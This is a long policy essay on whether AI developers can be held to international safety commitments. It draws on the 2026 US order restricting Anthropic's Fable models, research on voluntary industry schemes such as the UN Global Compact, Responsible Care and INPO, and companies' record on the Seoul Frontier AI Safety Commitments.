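Anthropic obeyed the order before anyone had established that it was lawful. The *Harvard Law Review* essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to doubt that it was. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. Export rules cover the "release" of a technology to a foreign person, but someone who types a question into Fable never receives the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face, but unsettled. Anthropic had already shown it was willing to fight the government by going to court over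 the Pentagon's designation, but with criminal penalties threatened that evening, it turned off the models and negotiated.

The order's terms show how a home state could obstruct an international body, although no such body had ruled on the two models. The licence requirement covered all foreign nationals, which on its face included staff at the UK AI Security Institute, whose earlier testing gave it no say in what followed. A home state could use the same power to deny foreign testers access to a model, even if an international agreement had promised it. It can also limit what its own testers publish. Days after a 2 June presidential order on AI, officials reportedly told the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

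Other governments had no vote on the decision. President Emmanuel Macron of France called it "strictly nationalist" and said he had pleaded forcefully for access, the Associated Press reported in Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI and Democracies to Cooperate* (2026). The controls ended after talks between Anthropic and Washington. France's pleas may have helped, but neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department gave them as a reason.

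A home state that can bind a company may not use that power to enforce what an international body wants. When the United States restricted who could use a finished product, its letter cited the danger of foreign military intelligence obtaining it, and the restriction did not enforce a summit pledge. US policy also changes quickly. President Biden's administration briefly placed model weights under export control, and President Trump's withdrew that rule in May 2025. The presidential order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models, but ten days later the Commerce Department demanded a licence from Anthropic. An international commitment that depends on a home state for enforcement can therefore weaken after an election, or when an administration changes its policy.

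The US government's power extends to companies other than Anthropic. Spencer Fane reports that OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to approved customers after a request from the US government, so an informal request can sometimes be enough. The Chinese government has similar power. In 2021 it cracked down on the country's digital platforms and, according to Daugirdas, cut the market value of Chinese technology companies by a trillion dollars.

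### Where companies are easier to bind

Advanced AI has many dispersed users but few producers, which Tallberg and colleagues describe as concentrated and highly resourced. A treaty on air pollution may have to cover millions of drivers, but a small staff could follow each leading AI developer separately, reading every safety framework and comparing it with each release.

Developers also have more direct control over their products than a government has over its economy. Anthropic could withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people in one evening because the model ran on servers that it or its cloud partners operated. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control, since anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, so rules for those models have to take effect before release.

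Lack of capacity, a common reason for states to miss their obligations, is a weaker excuse for a rich developer. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on Fable's cyber safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams, and it had a new filter ready less than three weeks after the order. Ambiguity remains a serious problem. Companies and governments have no agreed scale for how dangerous a bypass is, which is largely what Anthropic and Washington were arguing about. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one by four things:

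- how much ability it adds beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone could find it

Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. An international body would need no power over the companies to adopt or revise such a scale, and the scale would make later breaches harder to excuse.

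Domestic law is the most direct way to put pressure on a company. Officials can fine it, prosecute its managers or take away its permission to sell. Other states can do little of this to a government. Several private groups can also press a developer, though the June episode suggests they do not always press for caution.

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies computing power that the company needs. Rozenshtein writes that Amazon was also reportedly the partner that showed the bypass to the government. An owner or supplier may see problems that a foreign inspector would miss. But if Sacks is right that Anthropic refused to withdraw the model when the administration first asked, then the company knew of Amazon's concern and still did not act until it received a legal order.

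Customers mostly wanted Anthropic's models back, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting the company's position and asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Many users had earlier complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad. Customers can still make a developer's public promise legally binding by writing it into a contract. The law firm Spencer Fane advises companies that buy AI services to settle who pays for losses if a provider fails to keep its regulatory commitments. A large buyer could extend such a clause to a developer's safety framework, and an insurer could make cover conditional on the framework's tests. The developer would then owe money for a breach that an international body could only criticise.

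Employees know more about a company's conduct than any of these groups, and developers compete for a small number of skilled researchers. Rozenshtein warns that lasting limits on foreign employees' access to models would make such researchers very hard to recruit. Sofi compares the work of specialists who test for chemical or biological dangers to that of treaty inspectors, but these specialists answer to the company's board and chief executive, who can overrule or dismiss them. Anthropic's current safety framework includes protections for whistleblowers. A confidential channel to an outside body, with legal protection against dismissal, would let employees report broken commitments that managers ignore.

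### Executives at the G7 table

Some observers think this picture of companies under a government's authority no longer fits the largest developers. The heads of AI companies joined a G7 working session for the first time at the lunch at Évian in June 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI also met separately with many of the heads of state. Axios concluded that the companies are "now the equivalent of nation-states". *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (Brookings, 2026) describes "sovereigns of geography" sitting beside "sovereigns of intelligence", and argues that the companies operate beyond any single jurisdiction.

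Governments depend on a few companies for technology they cannot build themselves. Axios reported that leaders repeatedly told Altman they wanted dependable partners. Even the US government had reason to settle with Anthropic, because a long ban on a leading model could have weakened confidence in the American industry. A government that expects to lose from punishing a company will hesitate to do it, and the company can use that hesitation to negotiate better terms.

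Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attended the G7 meeting on 17 June while his company's two newest models were still offline on the US government's orders. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the same meeting that his company was American and "will be governed by the laws of the United States". France had invited the executives as guests, and later hosts need not do the same. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, interprets the guest list as a sign of governments' own ambitions. The list included an AI company from every G7 member because the other members did not want to depend on the United States.

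AI companies come closest to being the equals of states when they deal with foreign governments. Italy or Kenya can refuse an American developer access to its market, but it cannot order the developer to hand over a model, and it may lose more than the developer does if the model is withdrawn. The United States, as the developer's home state, can issue such an order, so it could undermine an agreement the developer had made with even twenty foreign governments.

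### What the differences mean for the design of a body

| Assumption about states | Does it hold for developers? | Consequence for a body's design |
|---|---|---|
| A state survives to face the results of a breach. | Partly. Large corporations usually last, but young companies can fail and owners can sell them. | Ask parent companies to sign. Require renewal or public withdrawal of a pledge after a change of control. |
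| Citizens and courts can hold it to its word. | Weakly. Owners, lenders and customers respond mainly to financial risk, and some want fewer limits. | Write commitments precisely enough for buyers and insurers to use in contracts. Give staff a protected way to report breaches. |
| It is a party to the treaty. | No. Treaties reach companies mainly through national law. | Require member states to pass laws by a set date. Treat company pledges as a supplement. |
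| No government stands above it. | No. The home state can override the company and block its cooperation with others. | Obtain the home state's agreement first, including its consent to foreign testing. |
| It may break rules because it lacks money or expertise. | Rarely for the leading developers. Unclear rules are a more common difficulty. | Put effort into shared definitions and severity scales before technical aid. |
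| Changing conduct means regulating many people and firms. | No. A few companies build the most advanced models and can withdraw those they host themselves. | Monitor each developer individually, and apply rules before release where a company publishes its weights. |

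## What membership did for companies in other industries

There are too few AI developers to compare members and non-members statistically, but the comparison is possible in other industries. Hundreds or thousands of firms have joined voluntary schemes that require more than the law does, and economists and political scientists have tracked both groups for a decade or more.

### The UN Global Compact

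The UN Global Compact, which began in July 2000, is the closest parallel to a multilateral AI body that signs up developers, because it is a UN organisation that enrols companies directly. A company joins by sending a letter in which its chief executive supports the Compact's ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. The company must then publish a progress report each year, but the Compact does not verify the claims in it (Berliner and Prakash, 2014, *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*). For most of the first decade, the Compact removed a company only after four years without a report. A reform in 2009 shortened this to two years.

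The light rules were deliberate. John Ruggie, the scholar most responsible for the design, described the Compact as a learning forum in which companies would publish case studies and good practices would drive out bad ones. In 2010 an interviewer asked Georg Kell, its director, whether the Compact had ever expelled a company for malpractice. Kell answered that it "does not make judgments", and that it kept the entry barrier low so that companies with serious problems could join and improve. Critics called the result "bluewashing", meaning that companies used their association with the UN, whose flag is blue, to distract attention from their conduct.

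To find out who was right, Berliner and Prakash followed 2,950 listed US companies from 2000 to 2010. Forty-two of them had joined by the end of 2009. The data came from the KLD ratings of corporate social performance. These give a company one point for each of several "strengths", such as recycling programmes and written human rights policies, and one point for each of several "concerns", such as hazardous waste, large emissions and major labour controversies in its supply chain.

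Berliner and Prakash treat strengths as easy to acquire and concerns as hard to remove. A company can earn a strength with a programme that achieves little, and the definition of the clean energy strength mentioned acknowledging that climate change affects the business. An earlier study by Chatterji, Levine and Toffel supports the distinction, as it found that a company's environmental concerns were associated with its past and future pollution, while its strengths were not.

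The main test compared the change in each company's ratings after it joined to the change over the same years at companies that stayed out. Members gained about 1.1 strengths and 0.5 concerns relative to non-members. In standard deviations, a measure of how widely companies differ, the increases were 1.45 and 0.71. When Berliner and Prakash compared each member with five non-members of similar size and profitability in the same broad sector, the increases were 0.89 and 0.36. The gain in strengths was not statistically significant in one version of the analysis, but concerns rose in every version.

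The evidence that joining failed to reduce concerns is stronger than the evidence that it increased them. There were only 42 members, and they already had more concerns than other companies before they joined. A company might join because trouble is building, and the same trouble would then continue to raise its rating. Berliner and Prakash tried to rule this out with an instrumental variable, a factor that makes a company more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect its conduct. They used the number of other companies in its sector that had joined. The estimated effects became several times larger, at 5.1 and 3.5 standard deviations. But a scandal affecting a whole sector could both encourage its companies to join and raise their concerns, so the instrument may not isolate the effect of membership.

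Raters might also have examined members more closely than non-members. Berliner and Prakash modelled this possibility and found that raters gave more scrutiny to members' strengths, but not to their concerns.

Bernhagen and Mitchell reached a more favourable conclusion in 2010. They compared members and non-members among the world's 2,000 largest companies. According to Berliner and Prakash, the comparison showed that members were more likely to have internal human rights policies and to appear on a list of the 100 "most sustainable" corporations. Bernhagen and Mitchell did not correct for the selection effect, so companies that already had such policies may have been more likely to join. Even if membership did produce the policies, their finding is compatible with the later one, because a written human rights policy is the kind of step that counts as a strength.

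Ownership may also matter. *Do companies follow through on CSR promises?*, a blog account of research at the University of Michigan, reports that privately held members of the Compact were more likely to carry out their declarations than listed ones, probably because of market pressure. Berliner and Prakash studied only listed companies, so their results may be too pessimistic for privately held ones.

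### Why a shared reputation attracts free riders

Political scientists often explain such schemes as clubs, as *The United Nations global compact* does for the UN's scheme. Cleaner air benefits everyone, so a company that pays for it gains little over its competitors. Only members get the goodwill that customers, investors and officials attach to a scheme's name, and this is meant to repay them for the cost of behaving better. But a company gets that goodwill by joining, whether or not it follows the rules.

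A simple calculation shows when following them pays. Let *b* be the yearly value of the club's reputation to a member, *k* the yearly cost of keeping its rules, and *p* the chance that the club catches and expels a member that breaks them. A company that complies gains *b* − *k*. One that cheats expects (1 − *p*)*b*, because it keeps the benefit unless the club expels it. Complying is therefore the better choice when

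*k* ≤ *p* × *b*

With the invented values *b* = 10 and *k* = 4, the club must catch and expel at least 40 percent of violators each year. The Global Compact removed companies for failing to report but did not judge their conduct, so *p*, the chance of being caught and expelled, was close to zero for every other violation. By this calculation, members would take cheap steps and avoid expensive ones, which is what Berliner and Prakash found.

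Cheating can also drive out honest members. If only 30 percent of members follow the rules and outsiders discount the club's name accordingly, *b* falls from 10 to 3. An honest member then gives up 4 to gain 3 and does better by leaving, while cheats lose nothing by staying. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists three difficulties: adverse selection, in which poor performers join to hide among better ones; moral hazard, in which members stop making an effort once inside; and free riding on the work of others.

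A club could avoid some of this by requiring less. Thrall (2021) points out that companies join by choice, so a scheme can go only as far as its members will accept. Strict rules may keep away the companies that most need them. But a scheme that requires little, like a shallow treaty, may have high compliance and little effect.

### Responsible Care before outside audits

The most thorough test of the club account comes from the American chemical industry. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and by 1990 only 14 percent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30 percent ten years earlier. Industry polls found that people did not distinguish between companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. In 1989 the main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

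*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required a company to work on reducing its waste, for example, but did not say by how much. Members assessed their own progress and sent the results to the association, which had not expelled any member for poor performance. A board member called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The lack of punishment was partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

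King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register in which plants must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They gave more weight to chemicals for which a smaller spill triggers an official response, so a pound of a highly toxic chemical with a one-pound limit counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit and subtracted that estimate from the plant's actual emissions. A positive result meant the plant was dirtier than its peers.

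Large, well-known companies and those that depended heavily on chemicals were the most likely to belong, which makes sense because they had the most to lose from a bad reputation. Companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to belong. After 1990, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that analysis relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it had little power to detect an effect. The safest reading is that membership did not speed up improvement.

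Total toxicity-weighted emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a simple before-and-after comparison of members would have made Responsible Care look successful. King and Lenox also found no sign that clean companies were leaving or that dirty ones were joining in large numbers, so the club did not collapse in the way the simple calculation would predict. The name may have kept its value because outsiders could not tell which members were following the codes.

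Later researchers had more data and a better way of dealing with self-selection. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. One of its instruments used the fact that a company joins as a whole while each plant pollutes separately. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey. Local pressure on that plant might lead Dow to join the programme, but should not directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant's emissions differ from those of similar plants outside the programme, membership is a likely reason.

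The later version of the study found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. Pollution across all plants in the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase equaled almost four years of typical reductions. The earlier version used fewer plants and found no average reduction, and only some of its tests showed an increase in air pollution intensity, of 7 to 9 percent. The lack of a reduction is therefore more certain than the size of the increase.

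The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69 percent. Comparing members with similar non-members gave a smaller estimate of 0.66. The larger estimate relies on the assumption that regulatory pressure over pollution encourages companies to join but does not otherwise affect accidents. This assumption could be wrong if the pressure also leads companies to replace old equipment.

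If the benefit is real, it is probably because accidents hurt a company more than routine emissions do. An explosion destroys the owner's equipment, makes the news and can also hurt competitors. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other chemical companies more after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry created its programme. Routine emissions attract less attention, so members had weaker reasons to reduce them. An AI developer might likewise work hard to prevent a public incident while neglecting a risk that outsiders cannot see.

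### After certification became compulsory

From 2005, the chemical association required members to be certified by outside auditors. According to the club account, this should have helped because auditors make violations easier to detect. Berliner and Prakash cited a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado as evidence that members began to pollute less than non-members once monitoring started.

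The published version contradicts that summary. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Both studies could have missed small improvements, but neither supports the idea that adding auditors was enough.

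The content of the codes may explain the disappointing results, since an auditor can confirm that a plant has a waste-reduction programme even if its waste has hardly fallen. Emissions data were also already public, so a certificate may have given regulators and campaigners little new information.

The American Chemistry Council still points to its audits and its members' progress. *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) counts nearly 1,200 plants under outside audit and reports a 45 percent fall in sulphur oxide emissions since 2017. It also reports a 2 percent rise in hazardous air pollutants, which it attributes to more plants reporting. It gives no figures for non-members, so readers cannot tell from it whether membership made a difference.

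ISO 14001, an international standard for managing an organisation's effects on the environment, has a better record. A site must pass an outside audit to earn the certificate. Potoski and Prakash found in 2005 that certification improved American plants' compliance with the Clean Air Act, and Berliner and Prakash attribute the better result to the audits. However, the other studies they cite had mixed results. Research on Mexican plants found better compliance, although the plants reported their own compliance, and an American study found lower emissions. A British study found no improvement in compliance, and another American study found no effect on environmental performance.

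The Clean Air Act also gave plants a legal reason to comply, and government inspectors could penalise those that did not. So Potoski and Prakash's result is good evidence that an audited scheme can help companies obey an existing law, but weaker evidence that one can make them do something costly that no law requires.

### Nuclear operators and their regulator

The most successful scheme, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), had a regulator behind it. American nuclear power companies set it up after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its founding chairman said the companies had realised that an event at one plant could affect them all: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." In a detailed 1994 study, Joseph Rees concluded that INPO was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

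King and Lenox, who summarise Rees's work, note that the nuclear power industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and that government regulation reduced the competition among them. INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. A company that ignored INPO's criticism therefore risked losing the income from its reactor.

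Rees's conclusion comes from a case study without a comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that when an industry has few companies, nearly all usually join such a scheme at about the same time, which makes its effect hard to measure. The commission might have achieved similar gains after Three Mile Island without the institute. Rees's study is better evidence of how peer pressure and regulation can reinforce each other than of how much the institute added.

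### What separated the schemes that worked

| Scheme | Who checks conduct | What a violator risks | Evidence on costly conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Compact | Nobody | Removal, but only for failing to report | No improvement, possibly worse |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The members themselves | Embarrassment among peers | Pollution no better or worse, accidents possibly fewer |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside auditors | Failing to obtain a required certificate | No detectable further change |
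| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors | Failing to obtain the certificate | Mixed, with better legal compliance in some studies |
| INPO | The institute, with a regulator able to inspect | A shutdown by the regulator | Safer plants, according to a case study |

The more successful schemes had outside checks, but so did Responsible Care in its later years, when the checks made no measurable difference. The schemes differ most clearly in what happens after a bad result. INPO's members faced an agency that could close a plant, and American sites with an ISO 14001 certificate faced inspectors who enforced the Clean Air Act. Andrew King, who co-wrote the first Responsible Care study, similarly says in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and usually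 have impartial evaluation as well.

Two American government programmes fit this pattern. Berliner and Prakash report that companies in a voluntary programme on toxic chemicals cut their emissions more than non-members did. The Environmental Protection Agency, which also regulates chemical plants, ran that programme. Members of Climate Wise, which the Department of Energy ran, appear to have done little beyond what they would have done anyway. These are only two cases, and other differences between the programmes could explain the results.

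A multilateral AI body would have to rely on its member states' regulators, as the UN's aviation agency does. For most leading developers, that means relying on the United States, whose order against Anthropic showed how quickly it can act. The body could imitate INPO by sending its findings about a developer to the developer's home state, but this would work only if officials there were willing to act on them.

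AI has few leading developers, so each could watch the others closely. But they compete much harder than regulated electricity companies did, so they have more to lose by holding back a product. It is also unclear whether developers think an incident at one company would hurt them all. If customers blame only the company responsible, its competitors may gain. Research on other industries suggests that blame often spreads. Barnett and King cite a study of car recalls in which General Motors lost more market value when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars than the recalling company did.

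### Pollution, reactors and AI models as things to measure

American law made plants report their emissions every year in pounds, so researchers could show that Responsible Care was failing. The reports did not include production volumes, and King and Lenox had to estimate each plant's size from its number of employees. They warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

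AI is one of the harder industries to measure. Developers' risk has no standard unit comparable to pounds of emissions, and companies have not yet agreed on how to score the severity of a bypassed safeguard. Researchers also lack a legally required, ten-year record of comparable figures for every developer. Outsiders can count published frameworks, completed tests and the days between a model's release and its safety report. These counts help identify broken promises, but most of them resemble the "strengths" in the KLD ratings or the procedures in the Responsible Care codes, and a company could do well on all of them and still release a dangerous model.

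Reactor safety is closer to AI in this respect, because severe accidents are so rare that a year without one is little evidence of how well a company runs its plant. Evaluators have to examine the equipment and the staff, including how the staff handle small failures. The equivalent at an AI developer would be to test a model before release, read internal incident records and find out whether managers overruled their safety staff. An evaluation of AI goes out of date far sooner, though, because a developer may replace its leading model within months, while a nuclear plant can run much the same reactor for decades.

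## Public safety pledges made at international summits

A summit pledge relies on publicity to keep developers to their commitments. Governments invite developers to a meeting, where the companies sign a common text promising some action by a set date. Researchers, journalists and campaigners then check whether each company has acted, and a company that has not is supposed to lose standing with customers, officials and its own staff. Signatories, like members of the UN Global Compact, get the goodwill when they sign, before they have to act, so the pledge depends on this later checking.

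The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed at Seoul in May 2024, are the best test of this idea for AI. They required signatories to publish a document by a deadline, so outsiders could at least see who had done so.

### What companies promised at Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the summit. Each company was to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The UK government's published text has eight numbered paragraphs.

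The first five are about managing risk:

- **I.** Assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- **II.** Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how the company chose them, and give specific examples.
- **III.** Describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights.
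- **IV.** Set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold.
- **V.** Keep improving the company's ability to do all of this.

Paragraph IV contains the pause pledge, a promise not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can keep its risks below the threshold. The company itself judges whether the safeguards are good enough. A note at the end adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but does not assign anyone to do so.

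The last three paragraphs deal with accountability. Companies must assign staff and resources to the work (VI) and report publicly on how they carry it out (VII). They may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, but they should still share these details with trusted actors such as their home governments. They must also explain "how, if at all," outsiders help to assess whether they follow their frameworks (VIII). Read literally, paragraph VIII allows a company to comply by stating that no outsiders help.

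An opening clause also lets companies change their approach as the science develops, as long as they publish the change and their reasons. A developer that openly rewrites its framework can argue that it has kept its commitment. This mattered when some developers later weakened their pledges to pause.

In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to speed up shared standards and help the public judge whether each company was doing enough.

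### Who published a framework

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tracks these documents. According to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by December 2025 four more companies (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) had joined the original sixteen, and twelve companies had published frameworks.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without publishing a framework for severe risks. Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices, which METR also left out of its list of twelve.

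The table gives the date of each company's first framework. The other columns follow METR's reading of the versions in force in December 2025.

| Developer | First framework | Sets capability thresholds | Conditions for halting development | Conditions for halting release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024, days before Seoul | Yes | Yes | Yes |
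| Naver | Mid-2024 | No | No | Yes |
| Magic | Mid-2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | February 2025 | No | No | No |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, full version in August | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | Early 2025 | No | Yes | No |

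Nine of the sixteen original signatories had published a framework by the end of the deadline month, and xAI had published a draft. Ten months later, the six companies on METR's list had still not published a framework. Any framework published since then is weaker evidence that the Seoul summit influenced developers, because a California law has required large developers to publish one since January 2026.

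Some of the published frameworks leave out parts of what the Seoul text described. Only six of the twelve frameworks set thresholds and say when the company would halt both development and release. Cohere's framework has none of these three elements and covers a different set of harms, including malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Amazon and xAI set conditions for holding back a release but none for stopping development, although the Seoul pledge covered both.

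The thresholds also differ between companies. For biological weapons, G42's threshold concerns help given to someone with only introductory experience of biology. Until Anthropic rewrote its framework in 2026, its threshold covered people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI considers how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Two developers could therefore test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold. Garfinkel hoped for shared standards, and the frameworks have converged more in their structure than in the level of risk they allow.

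The governments that had set the deadline did little to enforce it. In the Paris summit's statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, participants praised the Bletchley and Seoul meetings but did no more than "note the voluntary commitments launched there". METR and other private groups were left to check compliance.

### How much the summit added

The Seoul summit had little or no influence on three developers' decisions to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023. When the Seoul commitments came out, OpenAI's Anna Makanju said they would promote wider use of practices like the framework OpenAI had adopted the year before. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit. Google may have wanted something to announce at Seoul, but it had also seen two of its main competitors adopt the practice.

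The summit could have led to at most the remaining nine frameworks. Magic's is a doubtful case because it came out in mid-2024 and the UK government did not add further signatories to its page until 7 February 2025. Naver published its framework soon after signing, which may have been because of the summit or because it already planned to.

The other companies' publication dates are better evidence that the Paris summit had an effect. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in February, the month of the deadline, and xAI released its draft then too. These companies are based in three countries, have different business models and had gone many months without a framework. Without the summit, it is hard to explain why they all finished in the same few weeks. Legal duties don't explain the timing well. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*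 (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) dates the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to July 2025 and the signing of California's law to September 2025, both after the deadline. Companies knew that European rules were coming, but those rules did not set a February deadline.

This is good evidence that the Seoul summit affected when the companies published, but weaker evidence that they would never have published otherwise. Their leading competitors already had frameworks, and several of them worked together in the Frontier Model Forum, which was writing guidance on what a framework should contain. Regulation would probably have applied to most of them within a year.

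Comparing signatories with companies that did not sign should help, but the comparison is subject to the selection effect. One possible comparison group comes from an earlier American pledge. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists sixteen companies that made voluntary commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024. Ten of them also signed the Seoul commitments, at the summit or later, and eight of those ten appear on METR's list of published frameworks. None of the six that did not sign the Seoul commitments appears on METR's list. Excluding the three companies with earlier frameworks, the count is five of seven signatories and none of the six non-signatories.

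The six companies are Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. None of them competes to build the most capable general-purpose models, so they had less reason to write a policy on weapons or loss of control, whether or not they went to Seoul. Although the gap looks large, the comparison mostly shows that the summit attracted companies for which a framework made sense.

Chinese developers allow a more like-for-like comparison between companies that signed the Seoul commitments and companies that did not. Zhipu AI, 01.AI and MiniMax signed, while DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance did not. By December 2025, METR listed no framework from any of the seven, so on this measure signing made no visible difference in China.

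Zhang and colleagues report that four companies that had not signed at Seoul were among the seventeen Chinese companies that signed a national set of safety commitments in December 2024, under a state-backed industry alliance. The signatories promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. An update in July 2025 added risks from the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities, but it did not publish the results. The Chinese document closest to a Seoul framework came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit that had not signed at Seoul. It worked with the social enterprise Concordia AI on a model framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

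The summit probably brought forward five or six frameworks. Of the six companies that produced a framework or draft in February 2025, only Meta, G42 and Microsoft had policies by that December with thresholds and conditions for halting both development and release. Three is a modest number, but Meta and Microsoft are among the largest firms in the industry. The count also measures only whether companies adopted these policies on paper, not whether they maintained them.

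### What happened to companies that fell short

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, set up a public tracker that compares what the Seoul signatories have published with what they promised. The group drew attention to xAI, whose draft framework applied only to unspecified future models. xAI had said it would publish a revised version within three months, and in May 2025 the group pointed out that the deadline had passed. xAI published the full framework that August. The criticism may have led xAI to publish sooner, but the company had already said it intended to publish, and the document still came three months late.

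A larger dispute concerned Google. On 25 March 2025 the company made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available to the public without a model card. It called the release experimental and said it had tested the model for safety. Google published a short card on 16 April and a fuller one at the end of the month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including some by the UK AI Security Institute.

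At Seoul, companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model and to report publicly on its capabilities and limits. The text sets no deadline for the report and leaves unclear whether an "experimental" release to millions of people counts as deployment, so it does not settle whether the parliamentarians or Google was right. The parliamentarians had the better case on the purpose of the promise, since information about risks is most useful before people start using a model, but Google could defend itself on the literal wording. A rule requiring companies to publish the safety report on or before the day of public access, whatever they call the release, would have prevented most of the dispute.

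The letter also shows how slowly this kind of accountability works. By the time the parliamentarians complained, Google had published the missing documents and the model had been in use for five months. Some critical press coverage and the embarrassing letter hurt Google's reputation, but this harm was small compared with the advantage of releasing a leading model ahead of competitors.

Mistral AI signed the commitments at Seoul, missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing a safety framework, and was still on METR's list of companies without one that December. France nevertheless invited it to the G7 lunch at Évian in June 2026, and in November it signed a new French declaration on AI safety. An invitation is one of the few rewards that governments can withhold at a summit, but France is also Mistral's home state and had an interest in promoting a national champion.

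### A national pledge for comparison

The White House commitments of 2023 had no deadline and no required document. Seven companies signed in July of that year, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies made eight promises, including testing by internal and external teams, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what their models can do.

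The promises covered only future models, so signatories could keep selling their existing products as before. The first seven companies' promises applied to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, while the September group's applied to models more powerful than each company's own best.

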